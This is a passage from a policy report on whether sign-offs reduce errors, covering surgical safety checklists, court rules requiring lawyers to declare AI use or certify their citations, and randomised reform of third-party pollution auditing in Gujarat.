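A more popular explanation is that Ontario told hospitals to use the checklist without teaching them how. Møller and colleagues recount critics' objections that staff got educational material but no formal training, and that most hospitals didn't adapt the WHO's version to their own work. Leape argued that the checklist is far more complex than it looks because it depends on how staff behave and on the culture of the operating room.

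A randomised trial in Norway gives this explanation some support. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports the results of introducing the checklist, with lectures and information materials, to five surgical specialties at two hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group gets the intervention, in random order, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. Complications, including minor ones, fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, attributed the success to the structured way the hospitals had introduced the checklist.

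The 11.5% figure is a little low because it leaves out 820 operations in which the team should have used the whole checklist but skipped some or all of it. With those included, the complication rate fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. These figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations, well below the 19.9% before the checklist. Most of those teams used part of the checklist, which may have helped, but something else may also have reduced complications.

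Five specialties are also too few for random ordering to balance the groups. Orthopaedics adopted the checklist first, so it accounted for 55% of the operations after the checklist was introduced and 33% of those before. The effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, timing and the patients' health, which makes the trial better evidence than a simple before-and-after study.

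Scotland's results were also encouraging. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues of more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. The study linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Their death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Other patients' death rates did not improve in this way, so general progress in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and the other parts may have contributed.

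Training does not guarantee success, however. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that combined a checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before the programme and 1% after. Infections after bowel surgery halved, but infections after other kinds of surgery did not change significantly.

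### What teams say and what the record shows

Several studies have found that hospitals overstate their use of surgical safety checklists. Hospitals in Colorado reported that checklists were standard practice, but trained observers made 854 observations at ten of them and found that practice fell short (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

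Møller and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the hospital's own records. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist items on average, but in the recordings they mentioned only 47% at the right time. The table gives some of the items.

| Item | Operations in which staff said it at the right time | Operations in which a nurse ticked it |
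|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign in | 45 | 39 |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 | 43 |
| Patient is in the correct position | 0 | 43 |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 15 | 42 |

Many of the unsupported ticks were for checks that staff had done too early or silently. Staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually more than ten minutes before they finished closing the wound, which was too early to meet the researchers' standard. They also checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, without saying so. The figure of 47% therefore understates how much of the work they did. An early count is still a weaker safeguard, since a sponge can go missing afterwards, and the rest of the team learns nothing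 from a silent check.

Nurses were probably ticking the list as a block. In 31 of the 45 records, they had ticked all eight time-out items and nearly everything else. But the recordings show that the time out typically lasted about 40 seconds and that teams rarely covered more than half of its items. In nine operations the team held no sign out, yet only three records lacked one.

The study covered a single operating room, so other hospitals may do better or worse. Staff had agreed to be filmed, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

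False records could explain part of Ontario's result, but probably not all of it. If the checklist cuts complications by 31% when a team uses it, as at the richer hospitals in the first study, and Ontario's teams actually used it in half of their operations, complications should have fallen by about 15%. That is more than the Ontario study's margin of error allows. False records could explain the whole result only if teams used the checklist in less than about a third of operations. It seems more likely that many teams used the checklist badly and that the first study overestimated its benefit.

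Most other studies can't show how much each of these mattered, because few describe how teams went through the list, as *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) points out. The recent review *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* still associates checklists with fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. That is plausible for teams that use them as prompts.

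Hospitals can find out how their teams use the checklist by watching them. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018), independent observers followed teams at an Austrian university hospital through all three pauses. After each day, the observers wrote a report on what could improve.

### Infections and childbirth

The best-known success for checklists outside surgery came from intensive-care units in Michigan. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported that bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that staff insert into large veins, had fallen from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within a year and a half. ESCP's *Checklist principles*, a page from a European society of bowel surgeons, calls this a proof of principle for checklists. But the checklist was only part of the programme, which also gave nurses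 the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step and regularly gave each unit its own infection figures.

England then tried to repeat the result in a programme called Matching Michigan, which started at different times in different groups of units. The average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to about 1.5. However, it was already falling before staff received the training, and it fell no faster afterwards. Julian Bion and colleagues, who reported the results in 2013, concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections. Without the staggered start, the programme would have appeared to cause the improvement. The Michigan study had no comparison group, so some of its improvement might also have happened anyway.

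*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports a large trial that measured both what staff did and how many patients died at 60 pairs of childbirth facilities in Uttar Pradesh. One facility in each pair received a WHO childbirth checklist and eight months of coaching through a programme called BetterBirth, with the other as a comparison. Harvard University reported that four months after the coaching ended, staff at the coached facilities were still completing 62% of the items, 1.4 times the rate at the other facilities. But in both groups, 47 babies per 1,000 were stillborn or died within a week.

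Paper compliance can't explain this result, because observers watched what staff did at thousands of the births. Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, combined the data with two smaller trials in Indonesia and Pakistan and found that the checklist raised the use of 15 recommended practices by 24 percentage points. Staff took the temperature of mothers and babies far more often, but they didn't use the partograph, a chart for monitoring labour, any more than before. Many facilities didn't have the sheets. Facilities with the checklist had no better supplies than the others, and staff can't act on a prompt without the supplies it requires.

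Deaths did not fall significantly across the three trials. But in facilities and months with observers present, the checklist reduced stillbirths by an estimated 9.8 per 1,000 births. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist saves lives where staff use it. The observers may have encouraged staff to use it, which would fit the idea that outside scrutiny makes a sign-off more effective.

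The estimated fall of 9.8 stillbirths per 1,000 is too uncertain to rely on heavily, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 18.5. The average rate before the trials was about 16 per 1,000, so the estimate implies a drop of around 60%, which is hard to believe from reminders alone. Kaplan and colleagues, some of whom ran the original trials, acknowledge that they can't yet say which practices would have prevented the stillbirths.

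### When a completed checklist is false

Falsely ticking an item on the checklist usually does little to change who is liable for a surgical mistake. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the patient can generally sue the surgeon or the hospital, and a record of a complete count is a poor defence. American malpractice payments for "never events", such as leaving a sponge behind or operating on the wrong patient, came to $1.3 billion between 1990 and 2010, according to *Surgical checklists*. The WHO's checklist did not exist for most of that period.

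The record matters more when nobody can see what went wrong. A patient who develops an infection after surgery usually can't say whether she received antibiotics on time, because she was asleep or distracted. If the antibiotics item on the checklist is ticked, the hospital has written evidence that the team addressed it. Unless the drug chart contradicts the tick, she may have no evidence against it. A false tick can therefore protect the hospital when the patient most needs an accurate record.

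A nurse who ticks the box for a check that was not done risks being disciplined, because professional regulators can punish knowingly false entries in a patient's notes even if the patient comes to no harm. Yet she may have ticked it because a surgeon would not stop to talk, and she has much less power than the surgeon or the hospital's managers to make the team pause. Researchers have counted ticks, complications and deaths, but rarely lawsuits or disciplinary cases, so it is unclear how often anyone is punished for falsely completing a checklist.

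Video would make false ticks much easier to catch, but it depends on staff agreeing to be recorded. In Copenhagen, the hospital turned off the recorder if a patient or member of staff did not consent. Staff would have a good reason to refuse if managers began using the recordings to punish them.

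## Lawyers declaring AI use or certifying their citations

A lawyer's citation is much easier to check than a nurse's tick confirming that a conversation took place in an operating room, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether the case exists. Court filings should therefore be a promising place to test whether sign-offs reduce errors.

Courts began asking for new sign-offs because chatbots sometimes invent cases, with names, dates and quotations, and some people file the results without checking them. In Mata v. Avianca, a federal court in New York fined lawyers in 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT made up. By June 2026, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, listed more than 1,500 cases worldwide in which courts had noticed such errors, according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb,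 2026).

### The duty lawyers already had

American lawyers already vouch for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which apply in US federal trial courts, a lawyer (or a litigant without one) must sign every written motion and pleading. By filing it, she certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, existing law supports her legal arguments or she has a reasonable case for changing it. The rule also requires "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a lawyer who never looked up her cases can't plead ignorance. A judge can fine her, and will normally hold her firm responsible too.

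A lawyer who signs a federal brief citing an invented case therefore already breaches an attestation, or comes close to it. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a judge in the Eastern District of Oklahoma wrote that eleven filings by the same side were "trusted, but never verified". The judge found invented cases, quotations of nonexistent law and other errors across the filings, one of which was a motion for sanctions.

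Beyond this general duty, some courts require lawyers to disclose AI use, and others require them to attest that somebody has checked the citations. Here too, "certify" can mean either. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes a rule at another Texas court that has lawyers "certify" their use of AI on the first page of a brief, which is only disclosure. Some judges want both disclosure and attestation. According to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, asks filers to identify the AI-generated passages, name the tools they used and certify that they have checked every citation.

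### Canada's Federal Court asks for declarations

The Federal Court of Canada provides the clearest test of disclosure. In December 2023 it told parties to state in the first paragraph of a document if the document contained any AI-generated content. The Canadian Bar Association had wanted a longer consultation. The chief justice's office replied that the court's technology committee had worked on the issue for two years, according to Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*.

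The Federal Court clarified the rule in May 2024. Under *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), filers must declare AI use when its role "resembles that of a co-author", and can limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. They don't need a declaration if AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made herself. The court promised not to hold a declaration against anyone. It also urged people to check AI-generated content, and the person who signs a document remains responsible for its accuracy.

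A declaration tells the judge and the other side where to look for errors, but it does not correct them. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, said he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

Almost nobody declared AI use. By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*). The court posted videos in which Diner and another judge explained the rule. Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had declared AI use.

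In National Magazine's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*, Crampton suggested that the court received so few declarations because people might not be using AI to draft their submissions, might not know about the rule, or might be deliberately ignoring it. The first explanation can't explain much. Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences asked who was using AI, more than half the room raised their hands. People at conferences may not be typical, and a lawyer can use AI without putting its words into a filing. But if even one filing in a hundred had contained AI-generated text, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

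In June 2025, in an immigration case called Hussein, Canada's Federal Court penalised a lawyer for the first time for failing to declare AI use. He had cited several cases that did not exist, and he admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions. He said he had relied in good faith on a tool called Visto.ai and had not checked the cases it gave him. Associate Judge Catharine Moore found in an earlier ruling that the late admission amounted to "an attempt to mislead the Court", according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. In the costs order (Federal Court, 2025), she wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use", and ordered him to pay 100 Canadian dollars himself.

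Moore kept the amount low partly because the lawyer had apologised and had not charged his client. She also didn't want the government to benefit, because its lawyers had made matters worse by not responding to any of the court's four directions. Their silence is a bad sign for the declaration rule, which depends on the other side taking an interest in whether citations are real.

Crampton called the Hussein order "a signal". In October 2025, days before retiring, he warned that the court would not hesitate to order higher costs or begin contempt proceedings against lawyers who ignored the rule (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). He also said that almost two years after the court introduced the rule, very few lawyers had made declarations.

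### Why lawyers stay silent

Some lawyers may not know about the rule. The lawyer in Hussein did not mention it when explaining himself to the judge. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In another 2025 case, the Federal Court found that Munchang Choi, who was representing himself, had learned of the rule in an earlier case and admitted using AI, but had not made a declaration. The judge removed his motion documents from the file and ordered him to pay $500, according to Schofield (2025), in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*.

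Others may be unsure what the rule covers. In his video, Diner said that a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases on a topic must declare it, even if she then confirms that every case is real. He also said that the rule does not cover legal research software, so a lawyer whose research software includes a chatbot could reasonably think she is exempt.

Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, criticised the Federal Court's original notice on the day it came out. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI* (2023), he argued that there was no good reason to require a declaration when a person had properly checked the text. He also pointed out that the notice covered witness statements and expert reports, so lawyers would have to find out how other people had written them. The 2024 version exempts expert reports but still requires a declaration for text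 that someone has checked.

A lawyer also has a tactical reason not to declare AI use. Crampton said that a declaration would prompt the other side to examine citations more carefully. That scrutiny helps the court but is unwelcome to the lawyer. Her client may also ask why a brief that a chatbot helped to write cost so much. The court's promise not to draw an adverse inference does not bind the opponent or the client.

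A lawyer who doesn't declare her use of AI runs little risk if the text is accurate, because the court will probably never know where it came from. Authors who hide their use of chatbots from journals are in much the same position. The lawyers most likely to be caught are those who didn't check their citations, and they may not have read the court's notices either. Declarations are therefore likely to come from unusually careful lawyers, whose briefs need the least scrutiny. If judges took the lack of a declaration as a sign that no AI was involved, the rule could make them less alert to invented cases.

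### What the certificates cover

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first well-known certification order in 2023. At the start of a case, lawyers had to certify either that they would not draft any filing with generative AI, or that a person would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. A lawyer could therefore sign months before writing a brief. That may have made the certification a weaker reminder, since oaths in the honesty megastudy worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income.

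The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, planned a rule of its own but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were sufficient. Other courts have since gone ahead:

| Court | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, civil cases | In force by mid-2025 | A lawyer, or someone she authorises, certifies that she is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority" in the written argument |
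| Florida state courts | In force June 15, 2026 | Filers certify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately |
| Connecticut state courts | Issued June 2026 | Filers must independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced |
| Tenth Circuit (federal appeals court in Denver) | In force January 1, 2027 | Filers certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations |

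Florida's Supreme Court adopted its rule in May 2026 by amending Rule 2.515 (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*). It wanted to replace what it called a "patchwork" of local orders on disclosure and certification. The rule also applies to people without a lawyer (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Connecticut's judges backed their rule with sanctions that could end a case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). New York's guidance of October 2026 is closer to Connecticut's approach than to the Federal Court of Canada's, since it asks lawyers to verify AI output but not to disclose that they used it.

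The Tenth Circuit published its rule on November 20, 2026, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*. A year earlier, the court had received a brief citing eleven cases that the judges could not find and two that did not support the points they were cited for (Tenth Circuit, 2025). The September draft of the rule would have required filers who used AI to certify that a person had verified the legal analysis as well as the citations, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

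An important difference between these rules is whether a lawyer must sign every time or only if she used AI. The Tenth Circuit's draft covered only documents prepared with AI, so a lawyer could hide her use of it by leaving out the certificate, as lawyers in Canada leave out the declaration. Ontario avoids this problem by requiring a certificate with every written argument. The District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a single judge, also avoids it. The order requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify whether they used generative AI, so anyone who wants to hide it has to sign a false statement.

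Ontario's certificate, however, covers only whether the authorities are authentic. Chatbots also cite real cases that have nothing to do with the argument. One Canadian judge referred a lawyer to the regulator over a document that cited real cases but included fake quotations from them, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). The lawyer could have truthfully certified that the authorities in that document were authentic. The Tenth Circuit's rule would cover the quotations. A certificate that the legal analysis is sound would cover still more, but it would be much harder to prove false because lawyers often disagree about what a case means.

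Courts also disagree about who must do the checking. Ontario lets a lawyer authorise someone else to sign, and the Colorado order accepts a review by "the filer or another human". The title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) sums up a stricter approach. A paralegal can easily confirm that a case exists, but may be less able to judge whether it supports the argument.

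### Who pays for a false citation

A lawyer who puts their name to a brief can be found at fault for its errors even if another lawyer wrote it. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court who works alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers but not on him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

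The decision seems fair to the local lawyer, since he had little time to check and did not blame anyone else. But courts gain little from a local lawyer's signature if he signs whatever arrives an hour before the deadline. A fine would have given other local lawyers a reason to insist on seeing briefs earlier.

Under the care model from the start of the report, fines of this size seem too small to make checking worthwhile by themselves. Suppose looking up every case in a brief takes $300 worth of a lawyer's time and removes a 10% chance of filing an invented one. With a $3,000 fine, checking only just pays for itself even if the court is certain to catch her. With a $30,000 penalty, checking is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 10%. Public embarrassment and lost clients probably worry most lawyers more than the fine does.

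In 2026 a tribunal ordered Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended Ontario lawyer representing himself, to pay $31,150 in costs after he relied on AI-generated documents that cited nonexistent and irrelevant cases. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who co-founded the Canadian legal research company Courtready and tracks such rulings, told Law Times that the previous record was $17,550. A Toronto lawyer also faced criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading a court about AI use, so lawyers can face greater risk for concealing a mistake than for making it.

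The heaviest penalty may fall on the client. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that from January, the Tenth Circuit's judges will be able to respond to a violation by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, or dismissing the appeal. They can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees. A fine on the lawyer punishes the person who could have checked the citations, but dismissing the appeal punishes a client who probably didn't know they were false, much as ICML's rejections punished co-authors who had not written the offending reviews. The client may be able to sue her lawyer, but money is poor compensation for losing a case about custody of her children or her right to stay in the country.

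### Whether the new rules add anything

Critics say these rules duplicate lawyers' existing duties. One expert quoted in Law360's *Legal experts question trailblazing AI disclosure directives from Canadian courts* argued that lawyers must already make sure the documents they sign are accurate, so courts could simply remind them to verify what AI produces.

Judges have punished people under the older rules. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks AI orders, reports that a Colorado magistrate judge found that two litigants' invented citations violated Rule 11, although the litigants said they had acted in good faith. Spencer Fane's *Can't Say They Didn't Warn You* explains that Colorado's state appeals court began its analysis of sanctions with an existing rule on what a brief must contain.

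The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already have to check their filings, but that the court keeps receiving AI-assisted documents from people who haven't. This shows that the existing duty isn't enough, but it doesn't explain why people who sign filings without checking them would take a second signature more seriously.

A stronger reply is that a specific certificate removes excuses. The lawyer in Hussein said he had relied on a research tool in good faith. He could hardly have said so if he had signed a statement that he had opened every case himself. A specific certificate could also speed up sanctions, because the judge would only need to establish that the cases did not exist, without finding out whether the lawyer had used AI, which took four court directions in Hussein.

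No one seems to have measured whether specific rules lead to faster sanctions, and they do not guarantee tougher ones. Moore distinguished Hussein from an Ontario case, Ko v. Li, partly because Ontario had no comparable disclosure rule. Yet the lawyer in Ko v. Li had to take extra training and could not bill her client for the motion, arguably a heavier penalty than the $100 in Hussein. The Tenth Circuit's rule gives judges additional sanctions, but a rule could do that without requiring a certificate.

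The objection about duplication is weaker for people without a lawyer. Macintosh Zheng found that they had submitted the citations in 81% of the Canadian rulings on invented citations. The Federal Court explained that it applied its declaration rule to everyone because lawyers' duties as officers of the court do not extend to people representing themselves. In the US, Rule 11 applies to them too, but many have presumably never heard of it, so a plainly worded certificate may be their first warning that a chatbot can invent a case.

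These certificates shift little liability for American lawyers, because Rule 11 already makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it. They mainly make that responsibility harder to overlook and easier to enforce.

### Whether invented citations have become rarer

Charlotin found that the number of court cases involving invented citations fell worldwide in 2026, according to Henderson. He attributes the fall to greater awareness of the problem and better AI models. Certification rules may have contributed to that awareness, but they came too late to explain much of the fall. Florida's and Connecticut's rules date from June 2026, and the Tenth Circuit's is not yet in force.

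Better models alone could plausibly explain any fall in fake citations. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, an article in a Russian technology magazine, that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works. If chatbots stop inventing cases, even lawyers who never check their citations will file fewer fake ones.

The fall has not happened everywhere, either. Macintosh Zheng counted seven Canadian rulings in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in less than half of 2026. The number kept rising despite the Federal Court's declaration rule and Ontario's certificate. He expects the problem to get worse because invented citations now look more realistic. The Eastern District of Texas already had an AI rule when it reported "an increasing number of filings" that nobody had properly verified, and it responded by amending the rule.

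These increases don't show that the rules failed, since many more people were using AI to write legal documents. The counts also depend on how often judges notice a fake citation and choose to mention it. Charlotin's database listed only 54 cases from Florida over several years. If there are about 25 a year, chance alone will often move the yearly total by five or more, so it could take years to detect a modest effect from the state's new certificate.

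Comparing courts that require a certificate with courts that don't would be more informative. American federal trial courts are well suited to this because many assign cases to judges largely at random, and individual judges set their own AI rules. Researchers could take a random sample of briefs from one courthouse, look up every citation, and compare the results by whether the judge requires a certificate. This would also catch invented cases that the judges missed. Lawyers who appear before both kinds of judge might adopt the same habits everywhere, which would make the certificates look less effective than they are.

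Looking up thousands of citations is now practical. Courtready used software to check the citations in nearly 2,500 decisions of Canada's Federal Court, then had people read the suspicious ones. It found 38 in which the name of a case did not match its reference number (Mach, 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). Macintosh Zheng described them as innocent mistakes by the court. So even careful people will sometimes certify a citation that is wrong, and judges will need to distinguish a wrong number from an invented case.

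Courts could run a similar check on every brief as it arrives. Some already ask lawyers to link to their sources, which makes checking easier. A spokesperson for Quebec's Court of Appeal said that asking for these links reduces the risk of invented citations (Mach 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). British Columbia's Provincial Court also tells filers to link to the cases they cite and give the relevant paragraph or page. A lawyer who has to supply a link must first find the case, and the judge can open it instead of relying on the lawyer's word.

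## Outside auditors: naming the signer or changing who pays

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. It can't measure the emissions from every plant, so it relies partly on outside auditors to report them. An auditor should have less reason to lie about a plant than its owner does, but the owner usually chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore gains by passing the plant.

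### Why paid auditors go easy on clients

If an auditor reports a violation, the plant can hire someone more lenient next year. This can corrupt the results even if nobody offers a bribe. Lenient auditors win more clients, and auditors who skip the measurements can undercut careful ones on price.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes similar evidence from credit ratings. Researchers compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

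Reputation can limit the problem only if somebody cares whether the certificate is accurate. If they do, people will stop trusting an auditor who passes everyone, and clients will have no reason to buy her certificates. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked closure, so it needed a report whether or not anyone believed it. The regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them.

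### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 for plants that were likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited three times a year, sampled the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. In the care model's terms, losing certification was a large penalty, but the chance of detection was close to zero.

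Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant whatever the auditor reported, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew about these checks, but in the first year nobody told them what would happen if they did badly.

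In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the checkers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the researchers sent checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to measure how accurate ordinary audits were.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
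|---|---|---|
| Readings of particles in smoke that auditors put just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings that checkers put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors than checkers found a reading within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| All pollutants: average amount by which auditors understated pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

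Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. For particles in smoke, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the checkers found 59%. Auditors favoured figures just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted little attention and took no effort to invent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

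When the researchers surveyed both groups about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

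The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still exceed the limits. At plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment, one standard measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

The regulator's pattern of enforcement probably explains why only the dirtiest plants responded. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat to a very dirty plant but not to one slightly over the limit. If the regulator had ignored all violations, better audits might have had no effect on pollution.

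The new system seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which changes made auditors honest

The experiment tested the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the checks.

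The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, so the timing offers some evidence about its effect. Auditors under the new system had reported falling pollution at plants during the first year, but the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. However, the researchers introduced the bonus by showing auditors how they would have scored in the first year, and learning that their accuracy was being measured may have had its own effect.

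The bonus alone was probably too small to make honest auditing more profitable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had not been taking measurements would have to spend another 26,000 rupees to do the job properly. She would then have 26,500 rupees left if she earned the top rate, compared with 35,000 if she invented every figure and earned the bottom rate. Auditors had also become more truthful in the first year, before there was any bonus. Many may have feared losing future work.

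Random checks would have made that fear reasonable. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits had an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. The researchers also found tentative signs that audit firms working under the old system became more accurate after a checker had visited one of the plants they audited.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable, so checks alone would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest. If the fee rose without any checks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some back to the plant. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger experiment. A regulator that can afford only one of the changes doesn't know which to choose.

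### Making the audit partner sign in Britain

Taking the choice of auditor away from companies would be a major reform, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that had done it. A milder remedy is to let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but require an individual to sign the audit. Audit reports traditionally carried only the accounting firm's name. Britain changed this for financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2008, by requiring the engagement partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit, to sign in her own name on the firm's behalf. Under the law, signing did not by itself expose her to any extra civil liability, so the rule was a fairly pure test of whether a personal signature changes behaviour.

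Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies' audits from the first year of the rule with earlier ones, using matched companies in the US and other European countries to allow for wider trends. Abnormal accruals, the sign of manipulated profits also used in research on executives' certifications, fell after the rule. Fewer companies only just reached an earnings target, and auditors issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose.

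These results suggest that partners worked harder or became less willing to give clients the benefit of the doubt. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) also found an apparent benefit, as the number of analysts following British companies rose relative to the number following companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners already signed.

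The law that required the signature also created a new crime of knowingly or recklessly putting misleading statements in an audit report, punishable by an unlimited fine, according to *Audit-related provisions*, a summary by ICAEW, the English accountants' professional body. Both changes applied to financial years beginning on the same date. The law also began to let auditors agree with shareholders to limit their liability, which might have made them less careful. Comparing British companies with foreign ones can't separate the effect of the signature from the effects of these other changes, because they all happened only in Britain.

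### Naming partners in the United States

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, suggested that partners sign audit reports. It expected signing to make them feel more accountable, as it hoped certification had done for executives. Accounting firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect, and that personal signatures would expose them to lawsuits and make audits more expensive.

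After six years of argument, the PCAOB compromised. Since January 31, 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which the board publishes on its website, but the audit report itself still needs only the firm's signature. The board explained that a partner named in the report could become liable under securities law if a company reused the report when selling shares, but a partner named only on the form should not. It said it did not intend to expose auditors to additional liability.

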